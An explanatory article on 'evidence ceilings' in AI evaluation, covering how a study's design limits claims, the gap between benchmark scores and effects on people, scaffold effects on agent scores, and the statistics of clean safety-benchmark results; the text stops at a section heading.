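# Evidence Ceilings in AI Evaluation: How a Study's Design Limits What Its Result Can Claim

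## What an evidence ceiling is and the four kinds of evidence

An AI evaluation is a systematic assessment of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what happens when people use it. Most readers never see the evaluation itself, only a sentence or two about it in a press release, a purchasing memo or a system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model). They might read that "the model scored 90% on a medical exam" or that "the model improves patients' decisions". The exam result cannot establish the second claim, because no patient took part. Readers can easily infer it anyway, because it is plausible that a model that knows so much medicine would help the people who ask it for advice.

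A complete claim specifies a system, a comparison, an outcome, a population and a setting, and how firmly its author asserts it. To support the claim that a model "improves patients' decisions", researchers must measure decisions that patients make and have grounds for saying how those patients would have decided without the model. The exam covers the system and very little else. Getting from the exam score to a claim about patients requires linking assumptions, which are premises that connect what a study measured to what its author claims. Here, the assumptions are that exam questions resemble the questions patients ask, that patients describe their symptoms as fully as an examiner does, and that patients understand the answer and act on it. Each of these may be true, but the exam doesn't test any of them.

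An evidence ceiling is the strongest claim that a study's design can support, though the result may support only a weaker one. Because the ceiling depends on the design, researchers can work it out before the study runs from whom or what they plan to measure, under which conditions, and against which comparison. The medical exam can support only claims about the model's answers to exam questions, whether the model scores 40% or 99%.

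A study's evidence ceiling is separate from the strength of its actual result. Suppose a clinic randomly assigns 100 patients to have access to the model and another 100 to go without it. Of the patients with access, 60 choose the right kind of care, compared with 55 of those without. The difference is 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) runs from about −9 to +19 points. The design could have supported a causal claim, but the result leaves open whether access has an effect. With 2,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the ceiling would be the same, but the interval would shrink to about 2 to 8 points, enough to support the causal claim.

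A larger exam likewise gives a more precise estimate of performance on exam questions. A score of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 points either side on 200 questions, and about 0.4 points on 20,000. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that more benchmark items can sharpen the estimate for the tested operation, but a causal explanation still requires interventions or some other way to rule out rival explanations.

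Poor execution can also leave a study below its ceiling. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several threats, including control participants who start using the AI tool on their own, a developer who silently updates the model halfway through, and struggling participants who drop out of one group more than the other. A ceiling judged from the study's plan is therefore a maximum, which the study reaches only if it is carried out well.

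### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about AI systems comes in four kinds. The examples in the table are invented and all concern the same medical-advice model.

| Kind | What it consists of | Example | A sentence it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark evidence | Scores of a model's outputs on a fixed set of items, with no human users as subjects | The model answers 200 exam questions | "The model answered 180 of 200 exam questions correctly." |
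| Controlled-user evidence | Measurements of people doing set tasks with the system under conditions the researcher fixes | Volunteers read a written case, consult the model and choose a level of care | "Volunteers who consulted the model chose correctly in 60% of the cases." |
| Field evidence | Measurements from real use, such as logs, records or surveys | A clinic's records show which patients consulted the model before booking | "70% of the patients who consulted the model booked the right appointment." |
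| Causal evidence | Evidence from a design that identifies the system's effect on the stated outcome in the stated setting | The clinic draws lots to decide which patients get access, then compares bookings | "Offering the model raised the share of right bookings at this clinic by 5 points." |

The kinds of evidence overlap because causal evidence is defined by what the design can establish, while the other three are defined by where the measurements come from. A laboratory trial with volunteers can produce evidence that is both controlled-user and causal, and the clinic that draws lots among its own patients produces evidence that is both field and causal. Even a benchmark can yield a limited causal finding. A developer who runs the same exam with and without a search tool learns how the tool affects the score, but that is an effect on the model's outputs and not evidence about patients.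 Tests with a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person, belong with benchmarks because they also measure only model outputs.

Studies that produce controlled-user evidence are often called uplift studies. They measure how access to an AI system changes people's performance, usually by random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids the word "uplift" because it presupposes improvement, when access may leave performance unchanged or lower it. Organisations also use the word differently. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, has used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute for what bad actors might achieve with AI, and OpenAI, on the rare occasions it used the term, for differences between versions of a model. A reader who sees "uplift" in a headline should therefore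 check the study's design.

### Causal effects and how a design identifies them

A causal effect is the difference between the outcome with the system and the outcome the same people would have had without it. Statisticians write this with potential outcomes. Let Y(1) be a patient's outcome with access to the model and Y(0) the same patient's outcome without it, where 1 means the right kind of care and 0 the wrong kind. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). The average effect over a population is

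E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average. If the model rescues 15 patients in 100 from a wrong choice and misleads 10 who would have chosen well, the average effect is +5 points, and the average hides the 10. The exam score appears nowhere in this expression. It is neither Y(1) nor Y(0), because both describe what happens to a patient.

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. A complete estimand specifies the population, treatment, comparison and outcome before data collection. Small differences in wording matter. Suppose 60% of patients offered access to the model use it, and it raises their share of right choices by 10 percentage points. If the offer changes nothing for the rest, the effect of *using* the model is 10 points among those who used it, and the effect of *offering* it is 6 points among all patients offered access. Both figures are correct, but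 a clinic deciding whether to roll out the model wants the second. An author who chooses between them after seeing the data can always report the larger one.

No one ever observes Y(1) and Y(0) for the same patient at the same moment, so every study has to fill in the missing half from somewhere. Comparing users with non-users is the obvious way, and it can go badly wrong. Imagine that the model has no effect at all. Patients who read medical text with ease choose the right care 80% of the time, with or without it, and the rest do so 40% of the time. Three quarters of the users are easy readers, against one quarter of the non-users. The clinic's records will then show 70% right choices among users and 50% among non-users, a gap of 20 points that the model did nothing to produce. This is confounding: some other factor, here reading skill, influences both who uses the system and how they fare.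 In symbols,

E[Y | used] − E[Y | did not use] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | used] + {E[Y(0) | used] − E[Y(0) | did not use]}.

The left-hand side is the gap in the records. The right-hand side is the effect on the users plus, in braces, the gap that would have existed if nobody had used the model. In the example, 20 = 0 + 20. More records would make the estimate of the 20 more precise but would not help split it into its two parts.

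Random assignment removes the term in braces. If a lottery decides who gets access, easy readers fall into both groups in equal proportion on average, both groups score about 60%, and the estimated effect is near zero, as it should be. The lottery provides identification, the property of a design and its assumptions that lets the data determine the estimand.

Methodologists disagree about whether a study can identify an effect without random assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reserves causal claims for randomised designs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring systems, accepts either an assignment mechanism or stated identification assumptions, provided the study also names its estimand and tests how sensitive the result is. The looser rule seems better, as long as the assumptions appear next to the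 claim.

*From Benchmarks to Real-World Impact*, a conference report by Guo, Murthy and colleagues (2026), describes a study of a maths-learning product in schools, presented by the computer scientist Emma Brunskill. No lottery decided which pupils used the product, so her team measured how much each pupil's classmates used it, as a stand-in for the pupil's own use, and found a positive effect on maths scores. The method fails if classes with heavy use had better teachers, so the team ran the same analysis on reading scores, which a maths product should barely affect. The results supported the assumption that better teaching did not explain the effect. Such a check makes a causal reading more credible without proving it, and the claim should be worded accordingly.

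### Internal, external and construct validity

Identification concerns internal validity, which is whether the system, and nothing else, caused the difference between the groups. External validity and construct validity limit a claim just as much. External validity concerns which people, tasks, settings and versions of the system a finding applies to. Construct validity concerns whether the measure captures what the claim is about.

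A laboratory trial of the medical-advice model can have strong internal validity but weak external and construct validity. Volunteers are randomly assigned to use the model or go without it, so the difference between the groups can be attributed to the model. But the volunteers are healthy, they read symptoms written for them in advance, and none of them is frightened or in pain. Whether the result carries over to real patients is a question of external validity. The trial also records only a box ticked on a form, which is a proxy outcome, something easy to measure that stands in for the decision to go to hospital or stay at home. Whether it is a good proxy is a question of construct validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a well-identified effect on a badly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question". It adds that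 strength in one kind of validity does not make up for a gap in another, so a larger sample or stricter randomization would not make the form a better measure.

### Why the four kinds are not rungs of one ladder

Ranking the four kinds of evidence may be misleading, even though it seems natural to put benchmarks at the bottom, then laboratory studies, then field data, with causal evidence at the top. Medicine has long ranked evidence in a similar way. According to *The Pyramid Schema*, a history of these rankings, the evidence-based medicine movement has built hierarchies since the mid-1990s that usually rank a study's evidence by its method, and drawing them as pyramids was a step backwards.

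A single ranking of evidence fails for AI evaluations because causal identification and realism vary separately. The laboratory trial supports causal claims but is unrealistic, while the clinic's usage logs cover real patients with real symptoms but can't show what those patients would have done otherwise. Which is better depends on the claim. The trial is better for the claim that access to the model changes how people answer written cases. The logs are the right evidence for the claim that most patients consult the model at night, and a trial would be a waste of money. Even together, the two don't support a causal finding about the clinic's patients unless one also assumes that volunteers and patients respond alike.

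Because of this problem, several recent frameworks for AI evidence have dropped the single scale in different ways. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) offers two hierarchies, one for internal and one for external validity. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* numbers its levels, from claims about a single document field upwards, but warns that the numbers reflect the scope and consequence of a claim, not the methodological strength of the study. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) presents Praxa, a system that runs AI agents under controls and keeps a separate track of evidence for each claim, so that a benchmark run on one revision of the software does not count for the next.

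*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) holds that one can compare bodies of evidence only relative to a set of claims. One independent replication may outweigh many benchmark runs that share the same flaws when the claim concerns a biological mechanism, and a checked proof may outweigh any amount of informal argument when the claim is a mathematical theorem. Evidence can be ranked once the claim is fixed, so setting a ceiling has to begin with the sentence the author wants to write. It also requires two separate judgements, one about causal identification and one about realism.

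### Where the word "ceiling" comes from

Researchers use "ceiling" for several different limits and seem not to have settled on a standard definition for AI evaluation. *Synthesis of observational studies should consider credibility ceilings* (2009), which presents an early related idea from epidemiology, assumes that a single observational study can never give more than some maximum certainty, c%, about the direction of an effect. Its method adjusts each study in a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) for that cap and checks whether the overall conclusion still holds. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Fundamental problems with the “credibility ceiling” method for meta-analyses*, found substantial statistical shortcomings in the method and recommended against using it. The more basic idea that a study's design limits what it can claim does not depend on the calculation they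 criticized.

Two 2026 preprints introduced similar terms to AI evaluation but gave them different meanings. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defines an "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses about a model's risk under a fixed testing budget. Evaluators can compute this number in advance. Krueger, Krause and Pocquette (2026), in *RAGWarrant*, attach a "claim ceiling" to each class of evidence. Their software is for AI systems that look up documents before answering. It uses scores from other evaluation tools to decide whether a proposed change to such a system is fit for release, and checks that public statements about the result stay within the ceiling. A harness, the software that runs an evaluation, scores it and produces the report, can enforce a ceiling similarly with a claim gate, which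 blocks or rewrites any statement above the ceiling.

Krueger and colleagues use "evidence ceiling" in a sense close to the strongest claim a study can support. This ceiling can differ from Kaur's quantity. For example, a very large benchmark may greatly shift the odds on how often a model gives harmful answers to test prompts, but still support no claim about harm to users. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) presents a third kind of ceiling, a mathematical bound on how much evidence an AI-generated scientific result carries.

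Evidence ceilings differ from the common complaint that a benchmark has "hit the ceiling", which means that top models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Esposito and Zhang (2026) explain in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that models solve the easy items, so only a shrinking set of hard ones still distinguishes the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated, with higher rates among older ones. A harder medical exam would fix saturation and let buyers rank the leading models again, but it still would not test the models with real patients.

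## Why a benchmark score does not determine an effect on people

To set a ceiling, an evaluator first rewrites the claim as a complete estimand. "The model improves patients' decisions" is too vague. A checkable version might be "Among adults who contact this clinic about a new symptom, offering version 3 of the model alongside the clinic's website and nurse line raises the share who book the right level of care." Here, "alongside" means that patients without the model still have the website and the nurses.

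The author also has to decide what kind of claim the sentence makes. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026), a review of statistical practice, distinguishes between claims that an effect exists, that it has a certain size, that it is too small to matter, and that someone should act on it. It argues that a result supports a claim only when the claim, the study's design and the statistical method's guarantee fit together. A model that raises the share of correct bookings by half a percentage point has an effect, but the clinic may still be better off not paying the licence fee.

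After writing down the claim, the evaluator asks whether the data would come out differently if it were true than if it were false. If the clinic assigns access at random and has enough patients, the two groups would book differently if the claim were true but not if it were false. The exam fails this check because the model would answer 180 of 200 questions correctly whether it helped the clinic's patients or harmed them.

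### The gap in numbers

Let b be patients' accuracy without the model, meaning the share of cases in which they choose the right care. With access, each case can go one of two ways. In a share u of cases the patient adopts the model's answer, and a' is the accuracy of those adopted answers. In the remaining share, 1 − u, the patient decides without following the model, with accuracy b'. Accuracy with access is the average of a' and b', weighted by how often each route occurs, and the effect is the change from b:

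effect = u·a' + (1 − u)·b' − b.

The quantity a' describes answers that patients obtained with their own questions and then chose to follow. The exam used neither their questions nor their choices, so the benchmark score cannot be substituted for a'.

The table works the formula through for two worlds with the same exam score. Both worlds, and all their numbers, are fictional.

| | Helpful world | Harmful world |
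|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy without the model (b) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of cases in which patients adopt the answer (u) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy of adopted answers (a') | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on the other cases (b') | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy with access | 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84 | 0.25 + 0.30 = 0.55 |
| Effect | +0.24 | −0.05 |

A model that scores 90% on a benchmark can be right in only half of the answers that patients adopt. Suppose half of those answers follow a full description of the symptoms, and the model gets 90% of them right. The other half follow a description that leaves out the decisive symptom, and the model gets 10% of them right. Overall, 50% of the adopted answers are right.

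Because b' equals b in both worlds, the formula reduces to u·(a' − b). Access then helps whenever adopted answers are more accurate than the patients were on their own, and uptake changes only the size of the effect. This formula fails once patients choose which cases to hand over. Suppose they adopt the model's answer in the easier half of cases, where they would have been right 95% of the time, and keep the harder half, where they are right 25% of the time. Their unaided accuracy is still 60%. If 90% of the adopted answers are right, accuracy with access is 45% + 12.5% = 57.5%, a loss of 2.5 points. The adopted answers are 30 points more accurate than the patients' unaided average, but patients adopted them in the cases where their own judgement was best.

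### What the score leaves out

Five things stand between the score and the effect: the baseline, uptake, prompting, reliance and substitution.

A model's effect on people depends partly on their baseline, which is how accurate they are without it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, into conversations. With 650 online workers, it compared accuracy on the same questions for people alone, the model alone and people with the model. Some participants answered each question alone before they consulted the model. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held for any group, people who start at 60% accuracy would gain 15.6 percentage points (0.40 × 54 − 0.60 × 10), while people who start at 90% would lose 3.6. The calculation shows how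 one model can help novices and hurt experts, although the rates probably differ between strong and weak groups, and a second look at a question may fix some errors without any model.

People often use a model far less than its abilities would allow. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) compared two sets of predictions of the share of work tasks on which AI could save time with the share on which people used Anthropic's model Claude to a significant extent. The predicted shares were higher than actual use in every major group of occupations.

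Prompting, meaning what people type, largely determines a'. Chang and colleagues found that only 34% of their conversations followed the pattern implicit in a benchmark, in which the person restates the question almost exactly, the model answers and the person submits that answer. They also examined conversations where a participant using GPT-4o, the stronger of their two models, got a question wrong that the model had answered correctly on its own in all 50 attempts. The model gave the right answer in just 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of these failures therefore arose before the participant had a right answer to accept or reject. The percentages are approximate because a language model classified the conversations, and both models in the study are now old.

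Reliance is the choice of which answers to follow. The ideal user adopts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones, which would lift a' above the model's own accuracy, while an unlucky user does the reverse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, modelled a person who either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task alone at some cost in effort. This imaginary person accepts when the AI's stated confidence is at least

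a − λ/(1 + β),

where a is the person's own accuracy, λ the cost of solving the task and β the penalty for a mistake. A person who is never wrong (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, accepts at a confidence of 0.75 or more. Extra accuracy below that threshold is wasted, because the person ignores those recommendations anyway. An AI could thus climb from 90% to 95% on a benchmark and leave the team's results where they were.

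Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers to maximise the team's payoff instead of their own accuracy. On one synthetic dataset, a simple classifier trained this way was 16.5 points less accurate than the standard one, yet the team's realised payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and hospital deaths, the realised payoff fell, although the expected payoff that the training aimed to maximise mostly rose. The study shows that the most accurate AI need not be the best teammate, but it gives little reason to think that this is common, and it used an equation to represent the person.

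Substitution concerns what the model replaces. A patient who asks the model may skip the nurse line, in which case the comparison is between the model and a nurse. If patients also stop checking other sources, b' can fall below b even when they reject the model's answer. A new version of a model usually replaces the old version, so the relevant baseline already includes AI help.

### Benchmark twins

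Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, state the problem in general form. Let E be the rule that assigns to each possible state of affairs the benchmark evidence it would produce, and let D assign to each state the right action, such as "give patients access" or "withhold it". The benchmark supports the action only if D is constant over every state that yields the same evidence. Equivalently, there must be some rule φ that reads the action off the evidence alone:

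D = φ ∘ E.

A fiber is the set of all states with the same evidence. It is mixed if the right action differs among its states, and two states in the same fiber with different right actions are "benchmark twins". The helpful and harmful worlds are benchmark twins because both produce a score of 90%, but the clinic should give access in the helpful world and withhold it in the harmful one.

Further analysis of the same scores cannot separate twins. Any statistic T that an analyst computes from the evidence E, whether a leaderboard rank, an error bar or a calibration curve, is a function of E, T = h(E). Twins share E, so they also share T. A more accurate score doesn't help either. Mansouri and Arai ran a simulation with no benchmark error and varied how much the outcome in deployment depended on something the benchmark did not measure. Without any such dependence, the evidence was enough to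 determine the action for every candidate. At the strongest dependence they tried, it was enough for 45.4% of candidates.

The evaluator can settle the question by measuring something new or by making an assumption that rules out one of the twins, though in the second case the conclusion is only as credible as the assumption. In another simulation, Mansouri and Arai added a true constraint on the unmeasured quantity, and the share of candidates they could settle rose from 16.1% to 97.0% with no errors. In the clinic example, a linking assumption plays the same role. If patients' adopted answers are as accurate as the exam answers, and their accuracy on the other cases stays at 0.60, the harmful world is ruled out and the effect becomes u × 0.30. The effect is then positive for any uptake above zero, but its size remains unknown until someone measures u.

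The paper's tests on real data come mostly from chemistry and materials science, where one measurement stands in for the benchmark and another determines the action. Using Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests, Mansouri and Arai asked whether a compound's results on seven assays determine its result on an eighth. They report that 97.9% of the fibers (groups of compounds with the same seven results) were mixed, meaning that they contained both outcomes on the eighth assay. Even so, a policy of choosing the majority outcome in each fiber was wrong for only 1.19% of new compounds. Most of that success reflects how much more common one outcome is than the other, since using the seven assays removed only about 15% of the errors made by always guessing the more common outcome. In JARVIS, a materials database, the evidence was a model's prediction of formation energy, and the action depended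 on whether the band gap exceeded a threshold. There the majority policy was wrong for 20.3% of materials.

Their remedy was to decide without further measurement only where past cases with the same evidence all agreed, and to measure the missing property for everything else. False decisions fell to 0.027% in Tox21 and 0.128% in JARVIS. But the rule decided only 0.66% and 2.46% of candidates without measurement, so nearly all of the improvement came from measuring the missing property. They calculated that this is worthwhile in JARVIS if a measurement costs less than about a fifth as much as a false decision, and in Tox21 only if it costs less than about a hundredth as much.

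The tests included neither language models nor the people who use them, so the error rates are not evidence about either. The proof still applies to both because it does not depend on the subject matter, but it sets a very demanding standard. Even after a good trial, a different action would nearly always be right in some conceivable state, so in practice the standard is useful only once the evaluator has specified which states are plausible. Mansouri and Arai also offer a looser version, which accepts an action if its worst loss across the fiber is below a chosen tolerance.

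### The causal claim that a model comparison does support

Benchmarks can still support causal claims about scores. If an evaluator keeps the items and the harness fixed and swaps one model for another, the swap causes the change in score. In one respect, this comparison isolates the cause better than a trial with patients does, because both models can answer the same question and the evaluator can repeat each attempt to average out chance.

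Keeping the harness fixed matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps with tools. Their harness includes a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with tools, instructions and memory. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in one scaffold than in another, about twice the gap between different models in the same scaffold. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which presents a coding benchmark, reports smaller differences. The choice of scaffold barely changed accuracy for two of the three models tested, and for the third, one scaffold trailed the other two by 5.8 to 7.5 points. So an evaluator can't assume that the scaffold has no effect on a score, or that it explains every difference between scores.

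The scaffold may also change which model scores highest. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on compliance with banking conduct rules. Qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when the scaffold included a reviewer (93.6% of cases correct) and last when it could reach the bank's policy only through search (82.1%). The models' confidence intervals overlap, and the test for whether scaffolds affect models differently gave p = 0.07, so these results suggest that rankings can depend on the scaffold but do not reliably rank the models. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), a claim about the model alone requires several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold. Otherwise, the score describes one configuration. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing business AI systems, is stricter and treats a score as a record of how one fully specified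 system performed on a locked set of tasks, with no claim about other tasks.

Within those limits, "replacing model A with model B raised the score by 11 points" is a fully causal claim. Inferring from it an effect on a different outcome, such as "replacing A with B gets more work done", is an error.

On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off all access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, three days after Anthropic released it. This created a rare chance to compare a difference in benchmark scores with a difference in developers' work, because most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and measured their merge rate, the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that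 entered the project within seven days. It compared the change in this rate between the periods with and without Fable 5 to the change over the same days among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Assuming the two groups' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). For five ordinary model upgrades, where developers chose when to switch, the estimate was −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

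The study shows that a double-digit lead on a benchmark need not bring a comparable gain in real work, but its title claims more than its design can support. Before Fable 5 came out, 92.7% of these users' pull requests were already merged within a week, which left little room for a rise. In a sample of about 2,000, 95% were merged by the same developer who had opened them, so a merge mainly shows that a developer considered the work finished. The estimate also measures the effect of having access to Fable 5 rather than using it. Once the model returned, its former users named it in only 26.9% of their pull requests. Hua estimates the effect for a pull request that used the model at +2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Developers may also have saved time or written better code without changing the merge rate.

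### Whether scores track usefulness

A buyer could fairly object that this is too fussy, because models with higher scores tend to be more useful. Most people would rather take medical advice from a model that passes the exam than from one that fails it.

Some of the evidence for this reply is weaker than it looks. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* built a benchmark for each of a range of occupations and found an average rank correlation of 0.67 with scores on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. But GDPval also grades what models produce on their own, so the correlation is between two benchmarks.

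*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) provides better support. It randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 models or with none. People finished their tasks about 8% faster for each year by which a model was newer. Newer models generally score higher on benchmarks, so the kind of progress that benchmarks measure did reach users. On analytical and writing tasks, expert graders gave the models' unaided answers higher marks as training compute grew, with the best above 6 out of 7. People who used a model produced better work than people without one, but their work scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. Merali related the outcomes to release date and compute, not to benchmark scores, so a buyer cannot use the trial to estimate the effect of ten extra benchmark points.

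*ChatBench* tests the reply more directly. Across its questions, the model's accuracy on its own correlated at only 0.26 to 0.27 with how much people improved when they used it. Noise in the accuracy for single questions lowers these correlations, but probably not by enough to make the model's accuracy a good predictor of that improvement. GPT-4o led the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models worked alone, and by 5 to 9 points when people used them. How the evaluator poses the questions also matters. A model's score differed from the accuracy of people using it by 21 points on average when the model had to reply with a single letter, and by 10 when it could answer freely.

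To apply a correlation to a new model, the buyer needs the linking assumption that the relation between score and effect in earlier models, users and tasks also holds for the new ones. Suppose trials of eight earlier models had shown that correct bookings rose by two points for every ten-point rise in exam score. The buyer could then forecast a two-point gain from a new model that scores ten points higher, provided the claim is worded as a forecast. If such forecasts repeatedly proved right, the exam could become a validated proxy outcome. The relation could break if developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model could already do, as Hua suspects, because they wouldn't notice further progress on hard problems. A model developer could also raise the score by training on questions that resemble the exam, without changing anything else.

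It is easier to defend using benchmark scores to predict which of two models will work better with people than to predict how much better it will work. In *ChatBench*, the stronger model stayed ahead on average when people used the models, but most of its lead disappeared. A clinic that has already decided to offer a model can reasonably use exam scores to draw up a shortlist, but the scores don't show whether its patients would do better with the top-scoring model than with the nurse line.

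## What a benchmark result can support

After running the medical-advice model on 200 exam questions, an evaluator could report its score on those questions, say that it beat another model, rank it among ten models, claim that it has medical knowledge, or predict how well it will answer the clinic's patients. Each claim is broader than the one before and needs a check that the narrower ones don't.

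### A score on a set of items

The claim that the model answered 180 of these 200 questions correctly holds if the scoring is right. Scoring errors are a particular problem for agents, because a program or another model usually decides whether they completed a task. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real software bugs. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions. At that rate, an agent with an official score of 78% would keep about 64%. Running a do-nothing agent and checking a sample of passes by hand are precautions that take little effort.

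Most evaluators also want to draw conclusions about similar questions outside the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider set of similar questions). The margin of about 4 points on a score of 90% applies to generalized accuracy, and it is correct only if the 200 questions behave like independent random draws from that wider set.

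### A clean safety result

Suppose a model receives 520 harmful requests, as many as the widely used benchmark AdvBench contains, and gives no harmful answers. If its true harm rate on such prompts is p, the chance of no harmful answers on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.57% for 520 prompts. An evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harm rate on prompts like these is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

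Developers usually want to go further and say that the result is evidence of an acceptable model. Kaur's evidential ceiling, which limits how far one result can shift the odds, shows how much further they can go. Let p1 be the harm rate of a risky model and p0 the harm rate of an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of that result from the risky model divided by its chance from the acceptable one:

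Λ = [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]^n.

The new odds that the model is risky are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. With p1 = 0.1%, p0 = 0.05% and 520 prompts, Λ is 0.77, so an evaluator who started at even odds would still put the chance that the model is risky at about 44%. The 0.57% bound cannot separate the two rates because both lie well below it. The risky model would produce a clean result 59% of the time.

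To shift the odds by a chosen factor, the evaluator sets a target τ for the ratio (0.5 for a twofold shift, 0.1 for a tenfold one) and solves for n:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)] ≈ −ln τ / (p1 − p0).

If harm is ten times rarer, the evaluator needs about ten times as many prompts. Kaur uses this relationship to build a "claims ladder", which shows how many clean prompts each claim requires when the acceptable rate is half the risky one.

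| Claim after a clean result | Risky rate 1% | Risky rate 0.1% | Risky rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the harm rate | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds shift twofold towards "acceptable" | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A risky model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

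With 520 prompts, an evaluator can claim a tenfold shift in the odds if the risky rate is 1%, but only the upper bound if it is 0.01%. The right row depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as delaying a safe one needs the hundredfold shift.

A single harmful answer can be evidence for or against a model, depending on how rare the harm is. If a risky model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5% of the time, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers from the risky model and between two and three from the acceptable one, so seeing just one is evidence that the model is acceptable. If the harm is rare enough, and the acceptable rate is still half the risky rate, one harmful answer is evidence that the model is risky. Once the risky rate falls below about 0.13%, one harmful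 answer shifts the odds more than a clean result would.

Rescoring the recorded results cannot raise the ceiling. If an evaluator labels zero, one or two harmful answers a "pass", the likelihood ratio of a pass is a weighted average of the ratios for those three outcomes, so it can't be more extreme than the most extreme of them. The same limit applies to any grade or index computed from the results. A stricter judge who rereads the model's answers and counts borderline ones as harmful can raise the ceiling, because this changes p1 and p0. If p1 rises from 0.1% to 1% and p0 from 0.05% to 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds almost fourteenfold instead of 1.3-fold. But the claim then concerns a broader category of harm, and the model must also avoid borderline answers to get a clean result.

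A test that better separates risky models from acceptable ones also raises the ceiling. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, in which experts try to provoke harmful answers. Suppose the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a risky model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts if the two models gave harmful answers at rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the campaign would also succeed 85% of the time against an acceptable model, its failure raises the odds only 1.5-fold. These success rates are invented, and to measure the rate for risky models, evaluators need a reference model that they know can produce the harm. They must also count the whole campaign as one trial, because the experts base each attempt on the last.

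Fixed prompts may not be independent either, since benchmark authors often write many of them from one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by a design effect:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ the correlation between results within a template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274. At a risky rate of 1%, 274 is too few to keep the chance that a risky model passes below 5%. The correction is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the correlation directly when calculating a formal interval.

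Evaluators also need to say what they counted. In a test of Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that this gives a rate per prompt (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%), but users receive individual responses, and readers cannot calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

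Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint that assumes its harm rates instead of measuring them. Its mathematics is elementary and correct, and the rule behind the upper bound dates from 1983. The ceiling depends heavily on which two rates are compared. A clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds toward a harm rate of 0.05% by a factor of 1.3 if the alternative is 0.1%, and by a factor of more than 140 if the alternative is 1%. Readers can therefore learn very little from a likelihood ratio reported without both rates.

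### A difference between two models

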